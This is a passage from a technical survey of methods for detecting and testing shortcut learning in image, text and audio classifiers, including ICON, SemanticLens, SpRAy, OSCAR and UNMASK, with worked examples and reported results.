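| Linear classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference of averages | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Training on outlines of the object | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |

The ordinary probes' performance fell almost to chance. Part of the drop may be because pasted backgrounds look unnatural, but the probes trained on outlines lost much less on the same images. Probes for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor photograph. All these figures come from one layer of one network. The vectors still had some use, since moving activations towards "dog" raised the scores of dog breeds on about 70 per cent of images, compared with about half for most other classes.

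*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe may use correlated features even when the concept alone is enough for perfect accuracy. The proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the closest examples. If a correlated feature separates those closest examples correctly, giving it some weight widens the margin.

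Suppose a layer records marker strength as 1 or 2 for marked films and −1 or −2 for unmarked ones, and opacity as 1 or −1. All films with strength 1 show opacity and all with strength −1 are clear, while films at 2 and −2 can be either. A probe that uses only the marker separates marked from unmarked films perfectly, with a margin of 1. A probe that gives opacity half the marker's weight has a margin of 1.34, so training favors it. Scaled to length 1, its weight vector is (0.89, 0.45).

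This also undermines a popular way of testing whether a network uses a concept, which is to remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the predictions change. Take a network that uses only the opacity activation. After the removal, that activation becomes

0.8 · opacity − 0.4 · marker strength.

A film with opacity and a marker of strength 2 now has a value of 0 instead of 1. The prediction changes, so the auditor wrongly concludes that the network used the marker. The network responds to markers only because of the edit. In experiments on text classifiers, Kumar and colleagues found that repeatedly removing a concept also removed features needed for the task, and removed more of them as their correlation with the concept increased, until the classifier was guessing.

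### Sharing out a layer among the concepts

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trace these false alarms to testing one concept at a time. They ask how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the label. Their method needs a few hundred inputs with recorded concepts:

1. Put the concepts and the label in one table and the layer's activations in another, with a row for each input. Rescale every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
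2. Apply partial least squares, which finds a weighted sum of the concept columns and a weighted sum of the activation columns that vary together as much as possible. Subtract what this pair accounts for and find the next pair. Stop when a new pair adds less than 1 per cent of the total squared covariance between the tables.
3. Within each pair, rank the concepts by the size of their weights. Use the first concept to explain the activation sum, then add the others in order, and credit each concept only with the variation that those before it left unexplained.
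4. Add up each concept's credit over all the pairs, as a share of the layer's total variance.

The label competes with the concepts for credit, and whatever none of them explains is reported separately:

sum of all importances + unexplained share = 1.

The table below uses the model's final score on the first X-ray collection as the "layer" and omits the label to keep the sums short. Model F is a new, invented model that relies on both concepts.

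| Model | Recorded concepts | Opacity | Marker | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.10 + 0.80 · O | both | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A: 0.10 + 0.80 · O | marker only | | 36% | 64% |
| F: 0.05 + 0.50 · O + 0.40 · M | both | 84% | 16% | 0% |

With both columns, the method correctly shows that model A does not use the marker. Without the opacity column, it wrongly gives the marker credit, but the auditor can at least see from the large unexplained share that something is missing. In model F, the two concept effects are 0.50 and 0.40, yet opacity gets five times the credit because the concept ranked first is assigned everything the two share. Rane and colleagues chose this rule to reduce false alarms, but it can make a real shortcut look minor.

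Including the label also has a drawback. If nobody had recorded the marker in the collection of 20,000 films, a model that follows the marker alone would seem to have learned the disease. The analysis would attribute 81 per cent to the label and nothing to opacity, leaving 19 per cent unexplained.

### ICON's tests

Rane and colleagues first used artificial images of simple shapes, for which they knew the right answers. Of 100 concepts, 13 affected only the images and two affected both the images and the label. The other 85 had no influence on the images, although 60 of them were correlated with concepts that did. The team trained 90 networks and calculated each concept's true importance as the share of a layer's variance caused by varying that concept in the simulator. They then compared ICON with seven other methods, including probes and TCAV, on an error scale from 0 (perfect agreement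 with the true shares) to 1 (complete disagreement).

| Layer | ICON | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last internal layer | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Last internal layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

At the output, an ordinary regression measure, the drop in explained variance when one concept is left out, did slightly better than ICON. The difference in the internal layers came mostly from concepts that had no influence but were correlated with concepts that did. Raising that correlation from 0 to 0.6 multiplied the probes' importance scores for these concepts by 8 to 12, but raised ICON's by at most a fifth. The comparison somewhat favours ICON because the true answer is a share of variance, which ICON estimates directly, unlike probes and TCAV.

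The simulation also shows why importance in a layer differs from a concept effect. The 13 concepts visible in the images but irrelevant to the label accounted for 72 to 84 per cent of the true importance in the second-to-last internal layer, but only 1 or 2 per cent at the output. An auditor who looked only at the earlier layer would have reported 13 shortcuts that the networks did not use. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following each concept through several layers.

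The next test used photographs of skin lesions. The team pasted an image of a microscope lens onto 0 to 90 per cent of the melanomas and trained a network at each of ten levels. As the percentage rose, the lens's share of what the recorded concepts and classes explained at the output grew from about 0 to 43 per cent. The early layers encoded the lens even in the network trained without it, but that network had filtered it out by the last layers.

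They then gave this clean network test images in which the lens was increasingly correlated with melanoma, up to 0.94. ICON's figure stayed under 1 per cent in the last two layers, whereas the probe's rose to as much as 12 per cent. Rane and colleagues treat zero as the correct figure because the lens never appeared in the training images. That is reasonable, but an unfamiliar object can still disturb a prediction, and they did not report whether pasting the lens onto images changed this network's predictions.

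Two studies used brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and had no known answers to check the results against. In the first, a network distinguished binge drinkers from people who never binge with 60.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Of 30 recorded concepts, ICON attributed the largest share of the output to sex, and the label explained almost nothing more. A probe also ranked sex highly, but it ranked several health measures and drinking itself highly too. When the team retrained the network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3 per cent. About two thirds of the network's advantage over guessing had therefore depended on the correlation between sex and binge drinking.

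The second network estimated people's age from their scans, with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77 per cent of the output's variance to age and less than 1 per cent to all the other concepts together, leaving 22 per cent unexplained. The probe ranked many concepts highly, with employment status first. The team took the five highest-ranked concepts from each method, eight in all, and ran two checks:

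- They drew test groups in which a concept was no longer correlated with age. The error did not change significantly for any of the six concepts they could test this way. Employment status was not one of them, because some age groups had no retired people.
- They tested whether the prediction still depended on each concept after accounting for age and the other seven. It did for the scan date, reaction time and frequency of drinking, which were ICON's top three after age.

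The second result is a little less clear-cut because blood pressure only narrowly missed the significance threshold (0.0065 against 0.00625). But sex, income and employment status, which only the probe had ranked in its top five, were not significant in any test that could be run. Both checks covered only recorded concepts. The age network's split between label and unexplained variance resembles that of the X-ray model with the unrecorded marker, so neither ICON nor the checks can rule out a shortcut that is closely tied to age and missing from the table.

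Like probes, ICON relies on the assumption that concepts correspond to straight directions in the activations. If a network encodes a concept in another way, that concept is counted in the unexplained share along with concepts nobody recorded, and the method cannot separate the two. In the hidden layers of the skin networks, the unexplained share was at least about 80 per cent. Because ICON never changes an input, Rane and colleagues advise confirming its findings with separate tests.

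### Scoring each neuron against two lists

Recording 30 concepts for every image is a lot of work. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, avoid it by describing the network's individual units, its neurons, with the help of a vision-language model such as CLIP. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most and crops them to the part responsible. CLIP turns the crops into vectors, and their average represents the neuron. The auditor writes one list of valid concepts and one of spurious ones, and the neuron gets a score for each:

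valid score = max over valid phrases [sim(phrase, neuron) − sim(empty phrase, neuron)].

The spurious score is calculated the same way, using the list of spurious concepts. A separate method traces predictions back through the network to estimate how much each neuron contributed. A neuron that contributes strongly and matches the spurious list suggests a shortcut, and one that matches neither list needs a closer look.

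Dreyer and colleagues applied this to a standard network's class "ox". They found neurons for curved horns and for short, rough fur, but also for palm trees, carts and Indian people, which often appear in the training photographs of oxen. To check the last three, they generated pictures that contained them but no ox. When a picture contained only one of the three, its "ox" score was easy to distinguish from that of a real ox. When pictures contained all three, "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half of them. Testing the concepts one at a time would therefore have made the problem look much smaller. They also found some contribution from spurious or background concepts, such as snow for "shovel", in each of 26 other classes.

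The medical example was a network that detects melanoma. Some of its neurons responded to blue-white veil, a real sign of the disease, and others to rulers, plasters and reddened skin. Deleting 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer slightly improved accuracy on clean images, but adding a red tint to images without melanoma still lowered accuracy by over 20 per cent. Retraining on images with artificial rulers, plasters and red tints worked much better.

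The deletion probably failed because the images that activate a neuron most strongly don't show everything it responds to. Other neurons may respond to red skin more weakly, and some respond to several unrelated things. A neuron's similarity to "red skin" is therefore a reason to tint some images and query the network again, and we shouldn't treat the spurious score as a concept effect.

### Training a network to stop using a concept

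Deleting neurons removes information that the network might need for something else. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, researchers at the company Goodfire instead add a penalty to training that discourages use of a concept but allows the network to keep representing it. In its simplest form, training minimises

task loss + λ · average of (∇s(z) · v)²,

where s is the model's score, v is the concept's vector and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The term in brackets is the same sensitivity that TCAV calculates.

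They tested this on their photographs in which the kind of bird always matches the background, so the labels could not show which of the two to predict from. That guidance came from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds. Subtracting the average activations for one background from those for the other gave the vector for the background. Because the birds were the same, the vector did not pick up differences between species. On the worst combination of bird and background, accuracy was 51.6 per cent with ordinary training and between 93 and 97.7 per cent with different versions of the penalty.

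Under three of the penalties, the original background vector still detected the background almost perfectly. A probe would therefore have given much the same result for a network that depended on the background as for one that had largely stopped using it. But the most accurate versions made the background nearly undetectable.

Accuracy also depended on the choice of vector. When only the final part of the network was trained, it was about 90 per cent with the difference of averages and about 80 per cent with a probe's vector. A direction that detects a concept well may still be inaccurate about how the activations change with that concept.

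The team repeated the experiment with chest X-rays, where the label was a collapsed lung and the shortcut was the drain used to treat it. All 576 training X-rays with a collapsed lung showed a drain, and none of the 576 others did. Accuracy on the worst group was 33.3 per cent with ordinary training and 56.0 per cent with training on balanced data. The penalty closed most of that gap. Each group had only 25 test patients, so an accuracy near 56 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

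Training against a concept vector can also make the vector useless for later audits. The researchers found three ways this happens. In one, the vector stays fixed during training, and the network can start representing the background in a different direction, where the penalty has no effect. Recalculating the vector every 50 steps kept up with this change in their tests.

The network can also stop encoding the background. Some versions of the penalty multiply the sensitivity by the amount of the concept in the activations, so training can minimize them by shrinking that amount to zero. The network then cannot use the background, but a monitor has nothing to detect.

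In the third case, the information remains but no longer lies along a single direction. Suppose two activations are always equal on water, both 1 or both −1, and always opposite on land. Each averages zero on both backgrounds, so a linear probe does no better than chance, but their product is 1 on water and −1 on land. The researchers saw something similar when they applied LEACE, an existing method for erasing concepts, at a middle layer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original vector scored 0.44 and a newly trained linear probe scored 0.59, while a nonlinear probe scored over 0.98. Within two more layers, the linear probes could detect the background again.

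## Searching for shortcuts that nobody has named

If the guilty concept is on nobody's list, an auditor has to start the search from the data or from the model's behaviour. Methods for this follow a common pattern of up to three steps:

1. Find evidence that recurs across many inputs, such as the same corner of the film mattering again and again.
2. Name the evidence as a concept that a person can recognise.
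3. Test whether the model uses the concept, by changing it in the input and querying the model again.

Few methods complete all three steps, and the order varies. Once a search has named a concept, the auditor can add it to the table as a column and measure its effect, as with any other concept.

### Clustering heatmaps

The best-known early case comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from a class score and shares it out backwards through the network:

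Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ.

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in one layer, and zᵢⱼ is what unit i in the layer below contributed to unit j. If a unit with a relevance of 0.6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two units below, those units get relevances of 0.4 and 0.2. The relevances that reach the pixels add up to the original score and form the heatmap.

They compared an older classifier built on hand-made image descriptors with a deep network, using PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses, with average precision of 80.5 for the older classifier and 81.6 for the deep network, out of 100. The deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carry a source tag. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph,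 the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the picture as a horse.

Looking through thousands of heatmaps by hand is slow, so they automated part of the work in a method called SpRAy:

1. Make a heatmap for every image of a class and shrink it, for example to 20 × 20 values.
2. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it.
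3. Look for groups with many links inside and few to the outside. The eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links suggest how many groups there are, because each completely separate group adds one eigenvalue of zero.
4. Show the groups to a person, who works out what each has in common.

For the older classifier and the class "horse", SpRAy found four groups: horses with riders, hurdles, the tag in upright photographs and the tag in wide ones. The tag produced two groups, probably because its position depends on the photograph's shape. A cue whose position varied from image to image might not form a group.

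The researchers already knew about the tag from inspecting heatmaps by hand, so finding it again was a check on the method. SpRAy also found a group of the deep network's aeroplane heatmaps that highlighted the padding around the photographs, which manual inspection of the heatmaps for all 20 classes had missed. The team had added this padding to make the photographs square by repeating the pixels at the border, which for aeroplanes were usually plain blue sky. Changing how the photographs were padded strongly affected the network's output.

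The hurdles show how easy it is to misname a cue. Both classifiers recognised horses better in photographs with hurdles, so comparing accuracy would suggest that both use the hurdles. But the deep network's heatmaps highlighted the jumping horse and its rider. Horses look tall and slim in mid-jump, and this pose tends to appear in the same photographs as hurdles.

### Locating the cue behind a suspected attribute

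A person has to interpret SpRAy's groups, which is impossible if people cannot see the cue. For instance, networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally cannot. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called OSCAR for such cases. The auditor has to name a suspected attribute, such as sex or hospital, but does not need to know which visual cue reveals it.

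OSCAR compares the audited model with two others. The attribute model learns to predict the attribute from the image. The balanced model learns the same task as the audited model, from data in which the attribute and the label are roughly unrelated. The method then works as follows:

1. Make a heatmap from each model for every test image, divide it into regions, and rank the regions by average importance.
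2. For each model, take the median rank of each region over all images.
3. Remove from the audited model's ranks, and from the attribute model's, whatever a linear regression on the balanced model's ranks predicts. Correlate what is left. This is a partial correlation.
4. Calculate how much each region contributes to the correlation, and draw the contributions as a map.
5. Shuffle the regions 10,000 times to see how often chance gives as strong a correlation, and resample the images 10,000 times for a confidence interval.

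Suppose the auditor of a pneumonia classifier suspects the hospital but has not thought of the marker. With only five regions, the median ranks might be these, where 1 is the most important:

| Region | Audited model | Hospital model | Balanced model | Share of partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lung | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3% |
| Right lung | 3 | 5 | 2 | 11% |
| Heart | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| Corner with marker | 1 | 1 | 4 | 69% |
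| Lower edge | 5 | 2 | 5 | 17% |

The audited model's ranks hardly correlate with the hospital model's (0.10), because the audited model also uses the lungs. The partial correlation is 0.76, and most of it comes from the corner. The auditor now knows to look in the corner, but still has to recognise a marker there.

Achara and colleagues trained the audited models on data with strong planted correlations. For example, only 25 of 5,000 blond people in the face training set were men.

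| Data | Label | Attribute | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, celebrity faces | blond hair | gender | 0.85 to 0.97 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | fluid around the lung | sex | 0.76 to 0.92 |
| ADNI, brain scans | Alzheimer's disease | sex | 0.89 |

As they added more examples that broke the correlation, accuracy on the worst group rose and the partial correlation fell, to below zero for faces and towards zero for X-rays. The scores of a probe for gender hardly changed. On faces, it scored 0.98 for the most biased ResNet-50, a standard image network, and 0.97 for the balanced one, where 1 is perfect. OSCAR therefore tracked the model's reliance on the attribute much better than the probe did.

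They also used the maps to weaken the network's response to suspicious regions and strengthen it elsewhere. For ResNet-50 on faces, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 20.8 to 74.8 per cent. Shuffled maps gave an average of 21.1, which is good evidence that the locations matter. The gain was small for the same network on chest X-rays (25.9 to 30.3), and a second network did slightly worse.

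The significance test is less strict than it seems. It shuffles regions as if they were independent, but heatmaps vary smoothly, so neighbouring regions tend to have similar ranks. This makes chance agreement look rarer than it is. Correlations near 0.9 would probably remain significant under a stricter test, but weaker ones might not.

### Several shortcuts in one dataset

OSCAR's medians can also hide a region that matters in fewer than half of the images, because its median rank may be unremarkable. If technicians put the marker in the left corner on 40 per cent of films and elsewhere on the others, the map could miss it. In their 2026 study of multiple shortcut groups, Achara and colleagues therefore keep a separate pair of maps for each image. The shortcut map shows where the audited model agrees with the attribute model after controlling for the balanced model. The task map shows where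 the audited model agrees with the balanced model after controlling for the attribute model.

They joined the two maps and applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each image's maps as a mixture of a few recurring patterns in non-negative amounts. They used eight patterns and showed each with the ten images in which it was strongest. The study covered two kinds of network and five datasets: the faces and chest X-rays again, Waterbirds, the skin photographs of ISIC 2019, and Camelyon17, which contains tissue samples from several hospitals.

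On chest X-rays, the shortcut patterns were around the breast shadow or below the lungs, while the task patterns were in the lungs. Of the ten most typical images in one group of faces, nine were men, eight showed blond hair, and the network misclassified nine. The team chose which groups to display by their error rates, so the high rates in those groups are weak evidence. In a better test, the team used half of the images to estimate how risky each pattern was, then picked the riskiest fifth of the other half. Across the datasets, that fifth contained well over a fifth of the errors.

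The team masked the regions to test whether the networks used them. For ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, masking the task regions lowered accuracy by 26.5 percentage points, while masking random regions lowered it by 8.7 points. Masking the shortcut regions raised accuracy by 1.3 points. So the task maps locate evidence that the network relies on.

The results for the shortcut maps are mixed. If a network relies on a shortcut, hiding it should narrow the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups. With ResNet-50, hiding the shortcut narrowed the gap by 5.9 points on chest X-rays, but widened it by 1.7 on Waterbirds and by 9.7 on the tissue samples. Weakening shortcut regions and strengthening task regions inside the network narrowed the average gap for all ten combinations of network and dataset, by between 0.1 and 12.8 points. But weakening the shortcut regions alone did not reliably help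 on the tissue samples or skin photographs.

### Letting software name the evidence

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses an image captioner to name possible shortcuts in vision-language models that rank images by how well they match a phrase. The captioner describes every image, and a language model extracts things such as "tie" or "brick wall" from the captions. The method then compares how often each appears among the top-ranked images with how often it appears in the whole collection.

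In a search of a set of faces for "person", one model's top results contained "Asian woman" 18.7 percentage points more often than the whole set did, and "smiling" 12.3 points more often. These are only correlations, so the third step, establishing causation, is still missing.

Another approach finds candidates in a network's internal connections. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) treats a concept as spurious if the network relies on it for a class although the two seldom occur together in unbiased images. For a standard vision network, this identified "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds, without anyone inspecting the images. However, the definition requires unbiased images. The marker appears on 95 per cent of the pneumonia films in the collection of 20,000, so an auditor who used that collection as the standard would not flag it.

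*Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* (Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts found the shortcuts from its automated search meaningful. One dataset contained skin photographs with coloured bandages. To measure how classifiers handled malignant tumours next to a bandage, Kuhn and colleagues cut bandages out of unused training images and pasted them onto photographs of such tumours. Once a search has produced a name for a shortcut, this kind of edit can supply the third step.

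### UNMASK: from pattern to edited text

Text allows a more complete search because a program can check exactly whether a pattern is present. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) carries out all three steps for text classifiers.

Their main task is to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither, using sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset. Their second task is to recognise toxic comments in the CivilComments dataset. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a related language model, on each task.

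**Discovery**

1. A language model reads small batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation".
2. The method removes duplicates, runs the code on real examples, has language models check and repair it, and merges patterns that apply to much the same texts.
3. It divides the texts into two sets. In the first, it tests whether each pattern goes with a particular label, correcting for the number of tests. It repeats the test in the second set and keeps the ten best patterns.

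**Screening the predictions**

4. It takes texts that contain a pattern although their correct label is not the one the pattern goes with. If the classifier predicts the pattern's label more often for these texts than for texts without the pattern, the pattern passes. For X-rays, this would mean checking whether healthy patients get more diagnoses of pneumonia when their films have a marker.

**Removal**

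5. GPT-4o rewrites texts so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. For example, it might change "the man is not asleep" to "the man is awake". The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. Failed attempts go back for revision.
6. A paired t-test compares the classifier's probabilities before and after each rewrite. A pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it significantly lowers the probability of its label, by more than a set minimum.

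| Patterns remaining | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 625 | 1,695 |
| After removing duplicates | 395 | 506 |
| After checking the code | 301 | 418 |
| After merging overlapping patterns | 172 | 223 |
| After the statistical tests | 10 | 10 |
| After screening, for both models | 10 | 10 |
| Confirmed by removal, BERT | 9 | 10 |
| Confirmed by removal, RoBERTa | 6 | 10 |

The number of patterns fell to ten partly because Ravuru and Srivastava limited it, so more may have passed the statistical tests. The screening eliminated none of the ten in either task.

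On MNLI, word overlap had the largest effect. Pairs that share more than two words are associated with the answer "follows", and removing the overlap lowered the probability of that answer by 15.0 percentage points. Negation in the hypothesis is associated with "contradicts", and removing it had an effect of 7.9 points. RoBERTa did not rely on three of the contradiction patterns that BERT used, although both were trained on the same data.

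The pattern that combines words like "always" in the premise with words like "never" in the hypothesis had the strongest link to its label, yet it failed for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as proof that a strong link in the data need not lead to reliance. But the reported average drop was 7.4 points, nearly as large as for negation, and the pattern occurs in only 1 per cent of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to establish the effect.

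The edits also introduce some error, as six of 100 accepted rewrites in one check did not keep the correct label. In the worst case, if each of those six had lowered the probability by the full 100 points, the average would have fallen by 6 points. That is close to the smallest confirmed effect of 6.7 points, but it would not explain a drop of 15.

Results on HANS, a test set in which shared words are misleading, further support the finding that BERT used word overlap as a shortcut. Guessing would score 50 per cent on HANS. BERT scored about 52 per cent at first and 65 per cent after the best repair based on the discovered patterns.

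As a control, the same procedure was applied to film reviews, where it found words such as "excellent" and "worst". Five patterns in one dataset and eight in another were common enough to test, and rewriting the reviews to remove them confirmed none as shortcuts. The test rules out dependence on those particular words when the meaning stays fixed, which is a sensible standard for a shortcut. It does not show that the model has learned to ignore the words, as Ravuru and Srivastava describe it, because the rewrite has to keep the review's sentiment and may replace "excellent" with another word of praise that has the same effect on the classifier.

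Six of the ten patterns for toxic comments contained words for religious, racial or sexual groups. They covered six of the eight identities that people had annotated in the dataset, although the method had no access to those annotations. A simpler search for single words linked to toxicity returned only insults. UNMASK also found insults, and removing them had the largest effect, about 67 points for BERT. But an insult is good evidence that a comment is toxic, so a person still has to separate such patterns from shortcuts like mentions of a religion.

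When a comment contained several patterns, the rewrite removed them all at once and each received credit for the whole effect, so the figures are upper limits on each pattern's effect. In a stricter test that removed patterns one at a time, nine of the ten passed for BERT. The one that failed was exclamations, such as interjections.

### Captions for decisive sounds

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, search for shortcuts in sound recordings:

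1. Divide each recording into segments of a tenth of a second, silence different combinations of them, and record how the classifier's output changes.
2. Train a simple model to predict the output from which segments are silent. Its weights show which segments matter most.
3. Keep the most important tenth of the recording and silence the rest.
4. Have six audio-language models describe what remains.
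5. Have a language model read the descriptions for 30 recordings of a class and pick out five recurring concepts. Keep those that at least three of the six audio models support.

They built five pairs of sounds that naturally occur together, such as applause and laughter. For each pair they trained one classifier on recordings with both sounds and one on recordings without the accompanying sound. For the classifiers trained on both sounds, the table gives the average of the accuracy on the target sound and the accuracy on all others, so guessing would score 0.5.

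| Target and accompanying sound | Tested with it | Tested without it | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | laughter, applause |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | speaking, water splashing |

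Four classifiers did significantly worse without the accompanying sound, so they had learned the shortcut. The method identified that sound for three of them, but for the bird classifier it gave only "continuous sound" instead of wind. The dog classifier had not learned to use the clock, and no clock appeared among its concepts. For the five classifiers trained without the accompanying sounds, the method always identified the target and never the accompanying sound.

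Three successes out of four is promising, but with so few cases the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent. Bolaños and colleagues also count no false alarms, but this holds only for the sounds they had planned for. For the classifier that had learned applause without laughter, the concepts included "explosion" and "beep". The first was a misheard burst of clapping, and the second was probably music cut short by the silencing. An auditor who did not know the answer would have to investigate both. Silencing segments shows that the classifier needs them, but a segment can contain both laughter and clapping, so silencing it does not test the named concept itself.

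### Where the search breaks down

The methods differ most in the last two steps:

| Method | Finds | Names | Tests use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpRAy | groups of similar heatmaps | a person does | by separate edits, such as cutting out the tag |
| OSCAR | regions shared with an attribute model | a person does | by weakening regions in the network |
| Multiple shortcut groups | several patterns of such regions | a person does | by masking and weakening regions |
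| SPELUNKA | things over-represented in top results | a captioner does | no |
| UNMASK | text patterns linked to a label | yes, as code | yes, by removing the pattern |
| Audio pipeline | decisive segments | audio and language models do | for segments, not for named concepts |

Diffuse signals are hard to detect at the first step. If all the films from one hospital are slightly blurred, no region stands out. The heatmap might even point to the lungs, because blur is easiest to detect where there is fine detail, and this would falsely reassure the auditor. Achara and colleagues suggest that weakening regions helped little on the tissue samples because staining and scanner properties affect the whole image. UNMASK has a similar gap, because nobody can write a text's topic or style as a simple line of code.

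Captions can fail at the second step. Parent and colleagues argue that even a biased captioner gets the direction of an association right. Let α be the share of images containing a thing in which the captioner mentions it, and β the share of the other images in which it does so wrongly. Then, on average,

observed difference = (α − β) · true difference.

The observed difference has the right sign whenever α is greater than β. But if a captioner never mentions metal markers, α = β = 0, and the observed difference is zero however strongly the model favours them. The formula also assumes that the captioner is equally reliable on top-ranked images and the rest. Suppose half the films in each set have a marker, and the captioner mentions it on 80 per cent of marked films in the top set but only 60 per cent overall. Markers would then appear in 40 per cent of the top captions and 30 per cent of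 all captions, a difference that the model did not cause.

People can also read too much into a pattern. Non-negative matrix factorisation returns eight patterns when set to find eight, whether or not the data contain eight shortcuts. A bright region on a map may not be important. In the invented X-ray example, the lower edge supplies 17 per cent of the partial correlation, although the audited model and the hospital model both rank it lower than the balanced model's ranks predict. Achara and colleagues warn that such regions count as positive contributions, so their maps are not evidence of what causes the prediction.

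A broad search also involves many tests. SPELUNKA computes a separate 95 per cent confidence interval for each thing in the captions, and reports a difference if the interval excludes zero. If there were 200 things and no real differences, it would still report about ten by chance. The researchers reduce this risk by concentrating on differences of at least 5 percentage points and by checking a second set of faces. In that set, 14 of 15 differences had the same direction as in the first, compared with the seven or eight expected by chance.

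UNMASK deals with the problem more directly. Its 172 patterns and three labels make 516 combinations, of which about 26 would pass an ordinary 5 per cent test by chance. It applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the m results by p-value and accepts those up to the largest rank k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) · 0.05.

If only one combination stood out among the 516, it would need a p-value below about 0.0001 to be accepted. The correction limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted, and repeating the test on the second set of texts removes more false findings. Neither step protects against a confounder, because both sets come from the same dataset and share its correlations.

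## How often the detectors are right when the answer is known

Researchers test detectors on classifiers in which they have planted a shortcut, or on data from a causal model they wrote themselves. They can't count how often a detector is wrong on a real classifier, because nobody knows for certain which concepts a real classifier uses.

### Planting a shortcut

The usual test has five steps:

1. Choose a cue, such as a tag in the corner, and add it to the training images of one class.
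2. Train some classifiers on the altered images and others on the originals.
3. Add the cue to new images, to confirm that the classifiers trained on altered images use it and the others do not.
4. Run the detector on all the classifiers.
5. Count the misses (shortcuts that the detector did not report) and the false alarms (shortcuts that it reported in classifiers without them).

The check on new images is needed because a network can ignore a planted cue, as the network trained on red and green bars did. Without the check, a detector that correctly reported nothing would be counted as having missed the cue.

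The test must include classifiers without the shortcut, because a detector that always reported a shortcut would never miss one. Suppose 20 of 100 classifiers rely on the marker, and a detector flags 18 of them but also flags 32 of the other 80. Only 18 of its 50 flags are right, but a test on the 20 faulty classifiers alone would have shown a success rate of 90 per cent.

Some tests vary the strength of the shortcut. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adds a coloured square to the training pictures of dogs in 17 different proportions, from 0 to 100 per cent, and trains a network at each. It then adds the square to pictures of ships to see whether the network classifies them as dogs. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) also varies the kind of cue, using a coloured patch, a telltale background or a tint over the whole image. The cue matches the class in 50, 80 or 95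 per cent of the images, and even 50 per cent is a strong correlation because there are ten classes.

A "clean" classifier, trained without the planted cue, may still rely on accidental ones. *GridVQA-X* (2026), a test for models that answer questions about pictures, deals with this by filling the pictures with distractors that share the target's features. A model then has to follow the spatial relations in the question instead of looking for a colour or shape.

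### A tag, a stripe and a blur

The best-known test of this kind covers three types of explanation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate a child's bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise ten breeds of dog. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class. To confirm that a network used the cue, they calculated

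spurious score = P(network predicts the cue's class after the cue is added | it predicted another class before).

A network counted as relying on the cue if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. Among the invented pneumonia classifiers, model B would score 1 for the marker and model A would score 0. The test therefore leaves out networks that rely moderately on a cue, which are probably harder to detect.

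The first type of explanation was the heatmap, made by four methods. If a network relies on the tag, an ideal heatmap would highlight only the tag. The table shows how closely the actual heatmaps of tagged images resembled that ideal for two of the methods, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals as it works back through the network. Identical images score 1, and unrelated images score close to 0.

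| Images | Heatmap method | Network uses the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hands | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knees | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

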